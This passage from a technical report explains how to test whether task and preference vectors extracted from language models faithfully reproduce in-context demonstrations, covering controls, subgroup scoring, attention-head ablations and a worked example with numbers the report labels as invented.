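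Suitable data from real people may be hard to find. The dataset with a clear minority user simulates its users with eight reward models. In the dataset with human annotators, the five people Dong and colleagues studied agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so none of them was a clear minority user.

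## Which tests detect which losses

Average accuracy can miss a month vector that carries the wrong task, which a rival-task margin would expose. It can also miss a pooled vector that fails a minority of users, unless each user is scored separately. The table shows which losses each check from the earlier experiments can and can't reveal.

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot success | Demonstrations that don't convey the task | Anything lost in extraction or injection |
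| Stability | A vector that depends on which prompts went into it | A wrong task that comes out every time |
| Average accuracy after injection | A vector with little useful effect | A wrong task that is often right, or a harmed minority |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Inputs or people that the vector fails | A subgroup nobody thought to separate |
| Rival-task margin | One particular wrong task | A wrong task that isn't on the list |
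| Change of format | Dependence on layout, language or question type | A rule that is wrong in every format |
| Another user's vector | An effect that all users' vectors share | A topic or profession mistaken for a preference |
| Match of the full answer distribution | Differences from the prompted model, including in its errors | Demonstrations that conveyed the wrong task |

The last check is the closest to the definition of faithfulness, but its average can also hide a large mismatch on a subgroup of queries. With the measure from *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a divergence of 0.01 on 90 queries and 1.00 on another ten averages about 0.11, the same as a moderate divergence of 0.11 on every query.

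In the PrefEval test of UPSHIFT by Wang and colleagues, a weak injection raised the overall share of answers that respected the user's preference from 68.8% to 71.7%. On travel questions, the share fell from 65.4% to 64.2%. A drop that small could be chance, but the overall figure doesn't show it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for a vector for a model's own preferences between tasks. The vector shifted the model's choices by a similar amount when one of the two tasks was harmful, and a random direction of the same size had no effect.

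However, random directions can be a misleading control. *The Imposters Among Us* set the chance level for each of its geometric tests in two ways, once with randomly generated data and once with the real vectors with their shift labels shuffled. In two tests, the chance level from random data was about 150 times lower than the one from shuffled labels, and in another it was 100 times higher. This may be because real vectors share a large component and random ones don't. A good control should resemble the real vector in everything except the property being tested.

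### Reading, restoring and removing

Researchers can try to read a task out of a hidden state, restore the behaviour by injecting a vector, or destroy it by removing part of the model's computation, and each test supports a different conclusion.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how easily they could identify the task from a model's hidden states. In their view of in-context learning, earlier layers encode the task and later layers decode it into an answer. Their tasks included finding the first noun in a sentence and applying a logical operation to two binary numbers. For each task, they collected 100 hidden states from just before the answer. They guessed the task behind each state from its ten nearest neighbours and called the share of correct guesses task decodability.

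In Llama 3.1 8B, tasks with higher decodability generally had higher few-shot accuracy. Inserting the average hidden state of a task also helped more when the task was easy to decode, by up to about 14%, compared with about 2% for tasks that overlapped with others. Han and colleagues conclude that decodability directly reflects the quality of a task vector, but their averages for four-example prompts show that it can come apart from accuracy:

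| Condition | Word tasks: decodability | Word tasks: accuracy | Binary tasks: decodability | Binary tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| After training the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| After training the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| With an improved prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

With the improved prompt, the word tasks were almost perfectly decodable, yet the model got only about a third of the answers right. Training the last ten layers raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 points and left decodability unchanged. Han and colleagues point out that the decodability score also depends on which tasks researchers compare. Distinguishing a short-answer task from a French translation task would be easy even if the hidden state contained only the topic.

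A trained classifier also needs a control trained on shuffled labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict an object's colour from the model's hidden state. The right colour was among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. The same network scored 88% to 99% when trained on shuffled colours, so it had only learned which colours are common.

Nadaf also compared injecting the vector with decoding the hidden states into words, across 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, injection worked but decoding didn't reveal the answer, and in three, decoding revealed the answer but injection failed. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, injection gave 88% accuracy, while the right answer was among the top ten decoded words at most 5.6% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because an injected answer counted if it appeared within five tokens,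 whereas decoding covered only the next token. The small neural network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so the hidden states held some of the information in a form that ordinary decoding missed.

Successful injection shows that a vector is enough to produce a behaviour in a given prompt, but not that the model relies on the same vector when it reads the demonstrations. Improving on the model without a vector is also a weak test, because a vector that is only roughly right can produce a partial improvement. Yan and colleagues moved the hidden state in one of their small transformers to a chosen mixture of known tasks, and the divergence from the predicted answers fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they stayed in the same plane but mismatched the task vectors and the tasks, the divergence still fell to between 0.14 and 0.20.

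Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, but the result can depend on whether the model answers directly or reasons step by step. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied how Gemma 4 26B recognises matching relations. Switching off three attention heads reduced its direct answers to chance. With the same heads switched off, it got 100% right when it could reason step by step, so the task itself did not require them. If removing a component changes nothing, other parts of the network may have compensated for it.

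### Heads that support the answer and heads that suppress it

Removing a component can also improve the answers. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied attention heads that respond to the labels in the demonstrations. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7", and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang tested two families of rules in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

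Some heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. After sorting the heads on one set of prompts, Wang switched off each group on 500 new ones. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points without the suppressing heads, in all six combinations of model and rule family. Wang also measured how strongly the model favoured the right label:

$$R = \log p(\text{right label}) - \log p(\text{wrong label})$$

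The smallest model, on one rule family, shows how the two groups can cancel out:

| Heads switched off | Change in $R$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6% |
| Supporting | −0.25 | 49.4% |
| Suppressing | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.00 | 57.6% |

A researcher who removed both groups together and looked only at $R$ would conclude that these heads hardly matter. Accuracy and $R$ can also move in opposite directions. On the other rule family, removing both groups from the same model lowered $R$ by 0.14 and raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen when $R$ falls a lot on a few prompts that the model still gets right and rises slightly on many that it had narrowly gotten wrong.

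The models were only 55% to 61% accurate on these tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. When Wang replaced the suppressing heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, the gain from removing those heads was also less consistent, ranging from −0.2 to +7.4 points.

Todd and colleagues' method, which Wang didn't use to select the heads, could also include suppressing heads in a function vector, because it averages each head's effect over all tasks. A head that adds 0.06 on antonyms and takes away 0.02 on plurals has a positive average, so its output goes into both tasks' vectors. One group of heads did change roles like this, suppressing the right label in the digit task but supporting the right answer for antonyms.

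A vector that omits suppressing heads may be more accurate than the demonstrations but less faithful, because those heads are part of how the model responds to the prompt.

### Subtracting a head's average output

The output of a head also includes things that have nothing to do with the task. A head that reads from earlier words will write something at almost any colon, and a function vector includes that too. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, subtract it:

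$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the head's mean output on prompts for task $t$, and $\hat a_{\ell j}$ is an estimate of what the head adds at a colon in ordinary text, based on its average attention between pairs of words and the average content it reads from each word. Adler and colleagues choose the heads with the longest $r_{\ell j}$ and add up these differences. This takes one run per prompt and no shuffled labels.

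They compared both ways of choosing heads, with and without the subtraction. These are zero-shot accuracies for Gemma 2 2B:

| Task | Todd's heads, full output | Todd's heads, average subtracted | Adler's heads, full output | Adler's heads, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
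| Language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

With Todd's heads, subtraction helped on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth. It never helped with Adler's heads. Those heads also failed almost completely on capitals and currencies, so an unusual output doesn't guarantee a useful effect on the answer.

In GPT-2, a much smaller model, the vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector supplied the kind of answer but not the rule for choosing the answer. A test can detect this loss by reporting the share of answers that belong to the task's set of possible answers separately from accuracy, as *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* does.

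Subtracting the average for ordinary text leaves everything unusual about the prompts, including their format and topic. Isolating the rule would require subtracting the average for prompts with the same format and topic but a different rule. The choice of reference also mattered in Jumle's jazz experiment, where only subtracting the opposite sentence removed the topic and kept the dislike.

### Criteria fixed in advance

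Researchers usually try many layers, strengths and tasks, and some combinations will look good by chance. If 36 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 84\%$$

In August 2026, Shan addressed this by fixing the 36 candidates, the controls, the rule for choosing layers and the criteria for success before looking at the confirmation data. Shan tested whether an operation learned on one ordered set transfers to another. For the number 3, Shan took Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states when prompted for the previous number and subtracted its hidden states when prompted for the next one. Adding this difference to the hidden states for a prompt for the letter after "i" should change the answer from "j" to "h".

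Five candidates passed in the first round and three in the second, but only one passed in both. Without the second round, Shan might have reported four more transfers that didn't pass again. The model did well enough on the underlying tasks for only 12 candidates to qualify in the first round and six in the second, so the low total doesn't show that the other 35 transfers are impossible.

The controls also change how the one success looks. Shan measured how much of the gap between the two operations the intervention closed:

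| Added difference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Correct operation | 0.55 |
| Wrong operation, same length | 0.29 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.03 |

Much of the effect may come from something the operations share, because the wrong operation produced about half of it. A comparison with random directions alone makes nearly the whole effect seem to come from the operation. The result covers one model and one prompt wording, and Shan recorded the criteria privately rather than in a public registry.

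### A test for one preference

The following procedure combines these checks. It is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a user wants short answers except on medical questions. The demonstrations are past requests paired with the answers the user preferred. Of these answers, 80% are short and 20% are long, and all the long ones are medical.

The most likely wrong task is "always answer briefly". A mean-difference vector would probably carry it, as in the earlier 80/20 example. Other rules could also fit most of the demonstrations, so the first step is to write requests on which the rules disagree:

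| Request | Intended | Always short | Long if serious | Long if it has medical words | Match the request's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long request for a pasta recipe | Short | Short | Short | Short | Long |
| "Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin?" | Long | Short | Long | Long | Short |
| "Why am I dizzy when I stand up?" | Long | Short | Long | Short | Short |
| "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" | Short | Short | Long | Short | Short |
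| "Any good dramas about surgeons?" | Short | Short | Short | Long | Short |

Each row stands for a subgroup with many requests of the same kind. With 20 requests in a subgroup, a score of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%, so rare kinds of request need as many test cases as common ones. Some test cases should take a form that the demonstrations don't, such as emails or summaries, because Subbiah and colleagues found that many preference vectors weaken on a new kind of writing.

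Next, researchers run the model with the demonstrations in the prompt. If it gives a long answer about the landlord, the demonstrations haven't ruled out the "serious" rule, and researchers can fix this by adding another demonstration.

Once the prompted model shows the intended pattern, the researchers extract the vector and tune its layer and strength on half of the requests. If 80% of those requests are non-medical, a vector that makes every answer short satisfies the user 80% of the time, so tuning on the average score could select it. Tuning on the lowest subgroup score would give it 0%, because it fails every medical request. The researchers write down what counts as success before they use the other half. For example, they could require that the vector match the prompted model on at least 80% of requests in every subgroup and beat every control.

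Four controls cover different explanations:

1. A vector from the same requests with the short and long choices shuffled. It may still shorten answers, but it shouldn't treat medical questions differently.
2. A vector from a user with the same topics and the opposite preference, who wants long answers except on medical questions.
3. A random direction of the same length, in case any disturbance shortens the text.
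4. The original vector with its sign reversed.

A judge who doesn't know which condition produced an answer should also check that it is coherent and complete, because a broken answer can be short.

The main comparison is with the original prompt. These are possible average lengths in words:

| Requests | No demonstrations | Demonstrations in the prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-medical (80) | 200 | 80 | 90 |
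| Medical (20) | 200 | 260 | 110 |
| All (100) | 200 | 116 | 94 |

The vector seems to reproduce most of the prompt's effect and slightly overshoot it. On medical questions, it shortens the answers, whereas the prompt lengthens them.

To compare more than length, researchers can extend the divergence measure from single tokens to whole answers. Let $P$ be the model with the demonstrations and $Q$ the model with the vector. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$,

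$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In practice, the prompted model writes several answers, and the researchers compare the two distributions at every token and sum the results. Longer answers add more terms to this sum, so medical and non-medical requests need separate figures.

If the vector fails on medical questions, the weighted sum in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* suggests checking how much the medical demonstrations contributed to the vector. Training a vector of the same size to imitate the prompted model would show whether a single vector can encode the medical exception. If it can't, the next step is to try separate vectors for medical and other requests.

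If the vector passes, a removal test can show whether the prompted model relies on the same direction. With the demonstrations in the prompt, researchers remove the part of the hidden state that lies along the vector $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

If the model still answers briefly except on medical questions, it has another way to follow the preference. The vector would then adequately replace the demonstrations on the tested requests, but it would be weak evidence of how the model uses them.
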